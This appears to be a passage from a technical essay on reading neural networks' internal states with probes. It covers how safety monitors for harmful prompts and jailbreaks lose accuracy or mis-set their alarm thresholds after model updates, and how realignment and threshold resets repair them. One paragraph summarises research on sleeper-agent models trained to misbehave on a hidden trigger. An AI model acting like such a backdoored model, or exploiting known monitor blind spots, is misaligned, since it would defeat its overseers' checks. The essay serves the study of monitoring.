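- **The network encodes the information differently.** *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They did badly on unfamiliar tasks, but new probes trained on those tasks could still do well.
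- **The network has lost the information.** In this case, neither the old probe nor a new one can recover something that was available in the input.

An experimenter can distinguish these three cases by estimating the best possible score under the new conditions and then training a new probe there. Both steps usually need correct labels from the new conditions, which a company may not have once its robot is at work. The distinction matters for understanding or repairing the system, but the read-out is less accurate in all three cases. For example, if the cameras can no longer show where a worker is, the read-out of the worker's position gets worse even if the network makes good use of the remaining information.

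### Can a detector mark the limits?

Without a declared domain, a developer could try to detect when an input is unlike the examples behind the read-out. A common method is to measure how far a new state $z$ lies from the average training state $\mu$:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{+} (z-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the variables vary together in the training data, and $\Sigma^{+}$ is its generalised inverse. A difference of one metre therefore counts for more if the training data varied by centimetres than if they varied by kilometres.

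*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies this to a learned simulator of nuclear accidents. The paper compares ten physical quantities in each forecast with 2.9 million states from 9,900 training scenarios, and averages the distance over the forecast. It warns that a small distance can't rule out a large error. The simulator may predict the wrong accident while staying close to training states, and averaging can hide a brief departure from those states.

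*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a language model's safety training, and the method checks whether a prompt's activations resemble those from any known source. For each source, it sets aside $n$ examples and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of examples at least as far away as the new prompt}}{n + 1}$$

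If 4 of 999 examples are at least as far away, then $p = 0.005$. A prompt from that source has at most a 1% chance of getting a $p$ of 0.01 or lower, so a developer can set the false alarm rate in advance. A prompt with a low $p$ for every known source probably comes from a new source.

The detector's guarantee is the closest thing a read-out currently has to a statement of where it works, but it covers only part of what a safety case needs. It limits how often the detector rejects familiar inputs. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss, or establish how accurate a probe is on the inputs the detector accepts, so the developer still has to measure that accuracy with labelled tests.

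### Tests on generated states

Someone with a simulator of the same world can generate as many labelled tests as they like. They could draw 3,000 Othello games from a declared distribution, run each through the network and compare the decoded board with the true one. The sampling bound would then apply to the read-out as it does to any other model. The difficulty is choosing the distribution, and an experiment with chess shows how much that choice matters.

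Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves. Those with the most training data chose legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had an opponent play White against each network. The opponent always moved legally, and won the test if the network replied with an illegal move. One network, trained on 10 million random games, produced these results:

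| How White chose its moves | Games in which the network moved illegally |
|---|---|
| The legal move the network considered most likely | 17% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97% |

All three figures are correct for the games they came from. A sound network never makes an illegal move after a legal history, and none of the 24 networks was sound. Even a network trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust only after familiar openings, where the strongest opponent's success rate was under 40%. After 60 random moves, that rate rose to 86%. Many networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

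Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, but it was surprisingly weak. When it did get an illegal move from one of the networks trained on the most data, the decoded board would have allowed that move less than a fifth of the time, so the read-out was usually right about the move when the network was wrong. They decoded the board only from the last layer, after most of the computation had finished, so an earlier layer might still have used the board. Even so, testing the read-out can't replace testing what the network does, and each needs its own evidence of coverage.

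A search for failures can show that a network is unreliable but not that it is reliable, because a better opponent might find failures that the search missed. For chess, the rules supply the legal moves and the correct board for every test. For a warehouse robot, someone would first have to build a simulator that generates camera images along with the true position of every person. The read-out would then be tested only on situations that this simulator can produce.

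## Do the variables keep their meaning when a network is retrained or enlarged?

When a company retrains the network in its warehouse robot, it can reuse its evidence about a read-out only if the frozen probe still works on the new network. A designed simulator starts with an advantage because it is a separate program that retraining the robot doesn't change. Its variables can change meaning only when someone edits the simulator.

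### How a simulator fixes meaning

The makers of a simulator write down what each variable means. The warehouse program might have a variable named `worker_speed`, with a comment giving its unit as metres per second. A version number records which code produced which result. After each edit, regression tests rerun stored cases and compare the new answers with the old ones. One such case might check that a robot braking from 2 metres per second at the default rate stops after 2 metres.

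An edit can still change a variable's meaning without causing an error. Suppose `occupied` is true when any part of a person is inside the aisle, and a programmer makes the check faster by testing only the centre of the person's body. The name stays the same, and a stored test case with someone standing in the middle of the aisle still passes. But a worker who leans in from the entrance no longer makes `occupied` true, and the tests catch this mistake only if one of them includes such a worker.

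If a new version of a simulator changes the definition of "occupied", a reviewer can compare the two versions of the code and find the line that changed. Retraining a network changes millions or billions of unlabelled weights, and none of them holds a definition of "occupied" to compare with the old one. The only way to find out whether a probe trained on the old network still works on the new one is to test it.

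### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026) ran 2,520 such tests in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using two language models with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan trained linear probes at six layers of the original models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the models. The probes tested for four things in a prompt: a harmful request, a high-stakes situation, personal information, and whether an alarming request should actually be refused.

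Some of the updates were quantizations, which store a network's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The others were fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Duan used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory because it leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small set of extra ones. The "merged" versions combine the extra weights with the originals. QLoRA trains the extra weights on top of a quantized network.

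| Update | Tests | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization aims to preserve what a network outputs, and it seems to leave the activations roughly where they were. Fine-tuning has no such aim.

The 2,520 tests are not fully independent. Duan repeated each combination with five probes trained on overlapping samples. The merged networks are also nearly the same as the unmerged ones, and 98% of their failures coincide. The gap between 2% and 43% is much too large for this dependence to explain, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models.

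How well a probe held up depended almost as much on the variable being probed as on the update. Across all the updates, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. The figure for personal information may be partly due to the choice of updates, since two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text. But training the models on refusals left the refusal probe mostly intact, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade the probe for it.

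In 42 cases, Duan also trained a new probe on the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The models still represented the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe used. The variable had still lost its meaning by the definition in the warehouse case, because the frozen probe no longer read it correctly.

### Longer training

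When Dingeto (2026) continued training small networks in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the performance of frozen probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps. A later repair showed that the information was still in the networks.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-weight model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their probes read which word a prompt had paired with a name. For example, if the prompt paired "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", and asked about "lock", the correct label was "balance". Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for a probe frozen at the start, and to 79.2% for a probe refitted at each stage.

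Refitting the probe recovered only about half of the loss, which suggests that the pairing had also become harder to read, at least for a linear probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the loss due to a moved direction from the loss due to missing information.

Such differences are partly due to the length of training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language in which each symbol has several equivalent spellings. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of the spellings. The networks soon stopped producing the omitted spellings, but still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in the input. The networks' internal representations of the omitted spellings and the spellings that were kept diverged only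 after orders of magnitude more training steps.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to random noise in the training steps. Suppose each step moves the network a distance $\eta$. A steady push covers a distance $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but steps in random directions partly cancel and cover only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To cover a distance $d$, the two take

$$t_{\text{push}} = \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{noise}} = \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

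If the steady push takes 100 steps, the noise takes 10,000. Halving the step size raises these to 200 and 40,000. In the experiments, the time for behaviour to change scaled with the step size like the steady push, and the time for representations to change scaled like the noise. A probe that still works after a short update may therefore fail after a long one, and the network's behaviour may not show when this happens.

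### A direction can turn without harming the probe

Other probes have kept working after much heavier retraining. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of its model and to a distilled version, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model.

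The probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. Applying them to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35° between the base model and its successor.

A probe can keep working after the direction that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones has turned. Suppose that in the old network, which has two activations, the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by (1, 0), and the probe reads only the first activation. After retraining, the difference is (1, 0.58). The direction has turned by 30°, but the gap in the first activation is still 1, so the probe separates the prompts as well as before. It doesn't use the new difference in the second activation.

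Even when a turn reduces the gap, AUC may not fall much. If the difference turns by 30° without changing length, it becomes (0.87, 0.5), and the probe loses 13% of its separation. For bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.92 would then fall to about 0.89. The probes that Tsatsos moved to distilled models kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% expected from the angles alone.

The turn had little to do with safety, since directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts in the distilled models. The size of the turn also didn't predict how the AUC would change, so measuring the angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

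### Why the results differ

These findings come from different updates, variables and measurements, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Even reinforcement learning can change some models much more than others. Tsatsos excluded some models trained this way because their activations were almost identical to the base models', with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The model that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed evidently changed more.

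Duan's and Tsatsos's results also disagree less when their choice of prompts is taken into account. Both used XSTest, a collection that pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with similarly worded dangerous ones. Tsatsos trained every probe on it, whereas Duan used it only for the refusal probe, which was the most stable of the four.

Duan also counted results from six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose a layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easy to separate. A probe's best layer may be more stable than the others. In a third study, described below, AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the chosen layers but fell by up to 0.106 elsewhere. With a common default setting for training the probes, the largest fall was 0.157. No one has varied all of these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

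How much a network appears to change when it is retrained also depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight model on several tasks. The raw activations before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at all three layers examined. Chopra then passed both sets through sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. For a logical inference task, the similarity of the resulting features was only 0.557 in a late layer.

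A feature in these autoencoders is active only above a threshold, so a small change in its input can switch it off. If the threshold is 1 and the input falls about 10%, from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature drops from 1.05 to 0. High overall similarity is therefore weak evidence that any particular variable has kept its meaning.

Luo and colleagues' measure has the opposite limitation for this purpose, because it could miss a rotation of the whole activation space. They compared the activations for two equivalent inputs at the same point in training. A rotation would have moved both together and kept them similar, even though a frozen probe might have failed.

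### The same ranking can produce very different alarms

AUC measures only whether positive cases tend to score above negative ones. A company also needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm, and that threshold can become wrong even if the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful prompts have the same spread but an average of 2. The company sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger an alarm. An update then adds 1.3 to every score.

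| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless and harmful | 0 and 2 | 1.3 and 3.3 |
| Harmless prompts above 2.33 | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts above 2.33 | 37% | 83% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The order of the scores hasn't changed, so neither has the AUC. But a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would now get about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100.

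Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found an almost identical pattern in a real update. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the base version of Mistral 7B and set its threshold for 1% false alarms. On the chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and the share of harmful prompts detected rose from 40% to 79%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

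They made 18 such comparisons, all using publicly released models. In the first nine, mostly between a base model and its chat version, the false-alarm rate at least doubled eight times. In the other nine, mainly between versions of chat models, it at least doubled twice and fell by more than half once. The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not fully explain the contrast. None of the 18 probes had failed by Duan's AUC criteria.

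The one large fall in detection is more worrying for safety. Between two releases of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973. AUC declined only slightly in both Mistral updates, so checking it alone would not have revealed that one update caused many false alarms and the other made the probe miss most harmful prompts.

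An update can stretch the scores as well as shift them uniformly. If it multiplied every score in the example by 1.5, the ranking would again stay the same, but 6% of harmless prompts would exceed 2.33. Shire and Kim looked at 120 cases in the first group, across many layers, where the false-alarm rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The shift alone reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of cases, and the shift and the change in spread together did so in 86%. Both calculations use scores measured after the update, so neither could have forecast the change.

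Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves and found that the content of the training data mattered more than its amount. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times with safety data. After 100 steps, it was 1.4 and 10 times the target, respectively. Because the longer runs did less damage, Luo and colleagues' slow drift can't be the main cause here.

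The problem also occurs at the probes' default threshold, not only at thresholds set for a particular false-alarm rate. At the default, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones.

### Resetting the threshold and realigning the activations

The simplest fix is to set the threshold again. The company keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the new network and chooses the score that only 1% of them exceed. In the example, the threshold would move from 2.33 to 3.63, and this would restore the original rates.

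Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 prompts. In all nine comparisons in their first group, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. The detection rate doesn't necessarily recover. For the Mistral base model, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the update and reset. A new threshold also can't help a probe that no longer ranks cases correctly.

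For that problem, one can translate the new network's activations back into the old network's terms. This is called realignment. The company runs the same inputs through both versions and fits a map from the new activations, $\phi'(x)$, to the old ones, $\phi(x)$. One way is to choose the matrix $A$ and constant $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert A\,\phi'(x_i) + c - \phi(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The frozen probe then takes $A\,\phi'(x) + c$ as input instead of $\phi'(x)$. The inputs don't need labels, but the old network must still be runnable.

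Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations of model, variable, update and layer, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. Regaining half of the lost AUC or ending above 0.70 counted as a repair, which is a fairly low standard, but the typical results were much better. Probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Performance got worse when Duan mismatched the pairs of activations or used a random rotation, so the improvement depended on fitting the right map.

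Dingeto likewise restored probes in all nine cases tested, even where they had performed near chance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training must also have stretched or skewed the activations. Dingeto mainly proposes training the network itself to keep chosen content readable, which would reduce the need for such repairs.

Realignment is less reliable at restoring the threshold. Shire and Kim tested it on their 18 comparisons and nine fine-tuned models, 27 cases in all. The ranking was good both before and after realignment. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted much like the one above, and in 13 with a pure rotation.

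This is probably because a fitted map predicts the average old activations for each set of new ones, so its output varies less than the real activations did. The scores can keep their ranking despite this, but the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the few most extreme scores. A rotation keeps the lengths of the activations, which may be why it did better. Either way, the company has to check the threshold again after realigning.

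Realignment also can't restore a distinction the new network no longer represents. If the robot's new network represents only people who are moving, and nearly everyone in the paired camera images is moving, the map will fit well. But the realigned probe will still miss a worker kneeling motionless at a shelf, and only labelled tests that include such a worker would reveal the error.

Checks that take less work can help a company decide where to look first. Shire and Kim found that Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the layers where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. An estimate based on the scores of stored harmless prompts flagged 92% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the unaffected layers. Overall similarity between the old and new activations was no substitute. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, false alarms roughly tripled even though one standard measure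 of similarity never fell below 0.993 out of 1.

Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. For kinds of update it had never seen, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a new language model it was hardly better than the table, so it can help decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

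### One network that knows several games

A variable's meaning can also depend on which rules a network is following. Chawla and colleagues studied this with their MetaOthello networks, each trained on two versions of Othello at once. They used three variants of the normal game. In the first, a capture flips only the discs at the ends of a line. In the second, trapped discs disappear, and players can move next to any of their own discs. The third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the words for the squares, so that the word for C4 might mean G7.

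The networks were the same size as the original Othello-GPT and learned from 20 million games of each version. For each pair of versions, the researchers trained a separate set of board probes for each version on the same network. They then measured the cosine similarity between matching directions, such as the two for "D4 is mine", before and after applying the rotation that best aligned the two sets.

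| Standard Othello compared with | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the end discs flip | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| Trapped discs disappear | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Same rules, scrambled words | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The jump from 0.03 to 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to bring even random sets of 192 directions to a similarity of 0.68 (last row). But a rotation can't change the angles between the directions within a set. A similarity of 0.98 therefore means that these angles are nearly the same in both sets, and that the network stores the two encodings of the board in almost the same form.

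The rotation also worked when applied to the activations. Chawla and colleagues gave the network a standard game, rotated the activations at one layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. The network then predicted the matching moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last. Without the rotation, its predictions for the scrambled game were far worse than assigning every move equal probability.

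The games with different rules also shared their directions in practice. Editing the board with another game's probe worked nearly as well as using the game's own, even for the game with disappearing discs, where the unrotated directions were only moderately similar.

Sharing creates a problem when the rules conflict, because the same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network then has to allow for two positions at once. When only the flipping rule differed, the network used almost the same directions in both games for squares where the two boards usually agreed, and more distinct directions where they often disagreed. At the last layer, the chance of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed.

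The researchers traced how the network chose between the two sets of rules. Part of layer 4 marks the squares on which the boards disagree. Attention heads move information between positions in the list, and one of the eight in layer 5 passes this signal on. The rest of layer 5 then processes it further. To test this, the researchers looked at moves legal in only one of the two games. Normally, the standard game's moves received 48% of the probability. Changing the signal in those parts of the network could raise this to 68% or lower it to 1%, while changing a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

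In ordinary play, disabling the mechanism lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test of average legality would barely detect that the network had started to confuse the two games.

The network behaved differently when the other game was the one with disappearing discs. Those games soon include moves that standard Othello forbids. Of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still be legal under both sets of rules after ten moves, so the network was trained on almost no long ambiguous games. On such games, probes for the standard board were about 99% accurate at layer 5, but probes for the other board were only 67% accurate. The network had apparently begun treating the games as standard Othello early and stopped tracking the other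 board.

Steering the network towards the other game at layer 2 raised the accuracy of those probes to 77%. Steering at layer 5, which worked for the first pair of games, had almost no effect.

The probes for the second board were highly accurate on typical games of that version, and the network's weights never changed between the tests. A read-out can therefore become unreliable without any retraining, if the network applies different rules to the input from those the user assumes. To rely on a read-out such as "D4 is mine", the user also has to know which game's rules the network is applying.

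These results don't show that directions survive retraining. Each network learned both games together from the start, which favored using the same directions for both. A network that first learned standard Othello and only later learned a variant might change the directions it had already learned. The networks were all the same size, so the results don't test enlargement either.

### Larger networks and other families

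A linear probe for Othello-GPT has one weight per activation for each label, so a probe trained on 512 activations can't read an enlarged network with 1,024. Shire and Kim had to leave out the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the number of activations changed. Duan and Tsatsos also compared each model only with versions of the same size, so neither study provides direct evidence about whether a probe keeps working when a company switches to a larger network.

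Probes can fail to transfer even between networks of the same size. Dingeto moved probes between small networks that differed in their random starting weights, and the probes performed at chance in all six pairs. The order of the activations is arbitrary, so the seventh activation in one network has no particular relation to the seventh in another. Tsatsos's probes avoided this problem because each successor began with the base model's weights.

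An earlier result that Tsatsos cites fits this explanation. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions that would detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction found in one sleeper agent usually worked on others with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but it didn't carry over to a different base model.

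A fitted map could in principle connect networks of any size. A matrix can turn 5,120 activations into 4,096 as easily as it can rotate them, and fitting it only requires running both networks on the same inputs. Dingeto expects this to work between models, and cites earlier work that used such maps to transfer features from one language model to another. But the company would still have to measure a particular safety probe's error rate on the new network, because transferring some features doesn't establish it.

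The variable may also be missing from smaller networks. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained new probes on models from the Pythia family to read which of six words a prompt had paired with a name. The probes were right about two thirds of the time in models with 1 billion weights or more, but did about as well as guessing in those with 160 million and 410 million. A company that switches to a smaller network to save money might find nothing for its probe to read, however carefully it fits the map.

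## Can predicted consequences be checked against each other?

If a model expresses its predictions in variables with fixed meanings, a program can compare one prediction with another. For a read-out, the obvious comparison is between the states decoded before and after an action. Let $z_t$ be a network's activations after move $t$, $g$ the probe, $a$ the next move and $F$ the update rule. The decoded states are consistent if

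$$g(z_{t+1}) = F(g(z_t), a)$$

In other words, decoding the board after a move should give the same result as decoding the board before it and applying the rules.

### The check on one Othello move

In one opening, Black plays C4 and White answers with C3. After C4 it is White's turn, so "mine" means white, and a correct probe labels E5 "mine" and C4, D4, E4 and D5 "yours". The update rule then puts a white disc on C3, flips D4, which lies between C3 and E5, and passes the turn to Black. "Mine" now means black, so the expected labels are "mine" for C4, E4 and D5 and "yours" for C3, D4 and E5. The check passes if the probe gives these labels for the activations after C3.

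D4 is the only disc already on the board that keeps its label, because its colour changes at the same time as the point of view. If the network misses the capture, D4 switches to "mine" along with the other black discs, and the check fails on that square. The failure doesn't show which of the two decoded boards is wrong, or whether the probe or the network is at fault.

Some errors in the first board are easy to catch. If the probe had labelled E5 "yours", C3 would trap no discs and the update rule would reject the move as illegal. However, the check could miss a mistake about D5, because C3 doesn't affect that disc. If the probe gets its colour wrong both before and after the move, the two sides of the equation contain the same error and agree.

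The read-out has no equivalent of $F$, so the experimenter has to take the update rule from a designed simulator. The check therefore tests whether the decoded boards follow the simulator's rules, and passing it doesn't show that the network contains those rules. A lookup table of move sequences would pass at every move in tic-tac-toe because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, it could predict every board.

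A network can learn an update rule for its own activations. Teoh and colleagues trained networks to predict their next internal state. They proved that if this training succeeds perfectly, so that the state is enough to predict the next word, and the state and that word are enough to predict the next state, then the state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. But the learned rule operates on unlabelled numbers, so a person would still need $F$ to check whether the decoded board changes correctly.

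In Othello the check is actually unnecessary, since a program that knows the rules can replay the game and produce the true board. It is more useful where people know something about how the world changes but not what state it is in. The warehouse company may not know where a worker is, but it assumes that nobody moves faster than 2.5 metres per second. It can then replace the equation with a weaker condition:

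$$g(z_{t+1}) \in M(g(z_t), a)$$

where $M$ gives the set of states that the model allows. Suppose the decoded position of a worker shifts by 2 metres in half a second. That implies a speed of 4 metres per second, so either the read-out is wrong or the worker is running faster than the safety case assumes. The robot should slow down in both cases.

### What a simulator's makers can check

The makers of a simulator can run several kinds of check without any comparison with the real world.

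An invariant is a statement that must remain true whatever happens. In Othello, every move adds exactly one disc to the total, since flipping changes only colours. Physical simulators have conserved quantities such as momentum. Suppose a 10-kilogram trolley rolling at 2 metres per second hits a stationary 30-kilogram trolley and the two lock together. The momentum before the collision is 10 × 2 = 20, so the joined trolleys must move at 0.5 metres per second. If the simulator returns 0.6, the momentum has risen to 24 and the collision code has a fault. An invariant can miss errors that cancel out. For example, an Othello program that flips the wrong disc still has the right total.

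Repeatability means that the same state, actions and random numbers give the same result. If a robot stops after 2.00 metres in one run and 2.03 in the next, something outside the declared state is affecting the outcome, perhaps a value left over from the previous run. This check can't detect a mistake that the program makes every time.

Two ways of calculating the same state should also agree. Suppose a simulator of the braking robot calculates the distance covered in each time step by multiplying the current speed by the length of the step, and then reduces the speed. For a robot braking from 2 metres per second at the default rate, one-second steps give a stopping distance of 2 + 1 = 3 metres. Half-second steps give 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5 metres. Someone who doesn't know that the correct answer is 2 metres can still tell from the disagreement that the simulator has a fault.

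Model checking goes further and examines every possible run. Suppose two robots share an aisle that has room for one. Each robot is outside the aisle, cleared to enter it or inside it, which makes nine combined states. A robot gets clearance if the other is not inside, and the robots act one at a time. A model checker starts with both outside, follows every permitted action and records each new state until there are none left. It finds this run:

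1. The first robot gets clearance.
2. The second robot gets clearance, because the first is not inside yet.
3. The first robot enters.
4. The second robot enters and meets the first.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because it happens only when the second robot asks in the short time after the first robot gets clearance and before it enters. If the programmer changes the rule so that a robot gets clearance only while the other is outside and has no clearance, the checker can reach only five states. The robots are not inside together in any of them, which proves that they never will be, however long the program runs. For Othello-GPT, a checker would have to go through move histories, which far outnumber board positions.

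All these checks test whether the simulator agrees with itself and with rules its makers chose. A simulator of the solar system that uses only Newton's laws can conserve energy and momentum, repeat its results exactly and give the same orbits when they are calculated in different ways, but still be wrong about Mercury. General relativity slowly turns the planet's orbit in a way that Newton's laws leave out, and no internal check would uncover that omission. *General relativistic precession and the long-term stability of the solar system* (2023) reports that the astronomers Laskar and Gastineau ran thousands of simulations over billions of years, and that without the relativistic correction, Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated within 5 billion years in 60% of them. *Chaotic Disintegration of the Inner Solar System* (2014) puts the chance of instability with the correction at about 1%.

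### Signs of illegal moves in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT occasionally makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues studied how often this happens and whether they could detect it from the model's activations. Their probes could distinguish three kinds of illegal move.

They first measured how much probability the network gives to illegal moves in games it generates. If $p_t$ is that probability at move $t$, the risk of at least one illegal move so far is

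$$1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

The network's probability of making an illegal move, averaged over games that were still legal, stayed low but rose to 7.1% by move 58. The formula in the paper's appendix shows that this figure is cumulative, so the average risk is only about 0.13% per move, although the main text presents 7.1% as the probability at move 58 alone. The network actually made an illegal move in 11.5% of games. This share is higher partly because the average excludes games that already contain an illegal move.

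Cao and colleagues trained probes for legality by taking moves from 800 games and substituting illegal ones, keeping the earlier moves the same. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%. Another probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time. It did worst on discs placed on occupied squares, which is a little surprising, since a program can detect that violation by checking a single square.

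These probes need labelled examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built an unsupervised detector, which needs only legal games for comparison. It measures how far the activations travel between consecutive moves:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

A step that is shorter than usual for its move number counts as suspicious. The detector averages this suspicion over the four steps starting with the move in question, then subtracts the average for the four steps before it. Its AUC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for discs that trap nothing and 0.60 for discs on occupied squares. When the steps were measured in the features of a sparse autoencoder, the best of eight designs reached an overall AUC of 0.75.

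An AUC of 0.68 is well above chance, but the detector would be a very poor alarm. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it caught 66% of illegal moves and raised a false alarm on 32% of legal ones. It can score 50 moves in each game, so 1,000 games would produce about 16,000 false alarms. If 115 of those games contained an illegal move, it would catch 76 of them at most, and only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. An AUC of 0.75 wouldn't help much. Even the supervised probe would raise about six false alarms per game if its 11% error rate applied to legal moves.

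The detector also can't classify a move until three more have been played, which would often be too late for a robot. The experimenters inserted the illegal moves in these tests. When Othello-GPT produces an illegal move itself, the cause may be an error in its representation of the board, in which case its activations might look quite normal.

Cao and colleagues found that short steps tend to accompany illegal moves. They make no causal claim, which would require testing whether pushing the activations towards a violation produces one, and they left that test for later work. Nobody needs the detector for Othello, because `get_legal_actions` identifies every illegal move without error. The detector is of interest in settings where no one can write such a function.

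### Successive states in larger language models

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) contains the closest equivalent of the Othello check in larger language models. Three models with 20 to 70 billion weights played games with hidden information, and after each round linear probes decoded the models' beliefs about that information. The update rule was Bayes' rule, which determines how much a new observation should change a belief.

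Suppose an opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays action A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time. Seeing A should double the odds in favour of type 1, so a belief of 50% should rise to 67%. In general, if $b_t(i)$ is the decoded probability of type $i$ after round $t$, and $\pi_i(a)$ is how often that type plays the observed action, then

$$\log \frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log \frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log \frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_2(a)}$$

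Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sides over many games. It had fallen below half its initial value by round 10, and by turn 3 in poker and in a word game with a secret impostor. The decoded beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in response to new evidence in early rounds, but by too little later.

This check can catch a belief that drifts or gets stuck, but it tests only changes in the belief, so a model that starts with a badly wrong belief and updates it correctly gets a perfect score. Some of the decline may also come from the probes, because the difference between two noisy read-outs is noisier than either one.

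The update rule is even simpler if the state shouldn't change. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a language model secretly selects a target and holds a conversation about it. After every turn, the experimenters copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy which target it selected, and measure how far the probabilities have shifted. A model could keep naming the same target while giving answers that fit a different one, so they also have a language model judge whether the visible answers are consistent.

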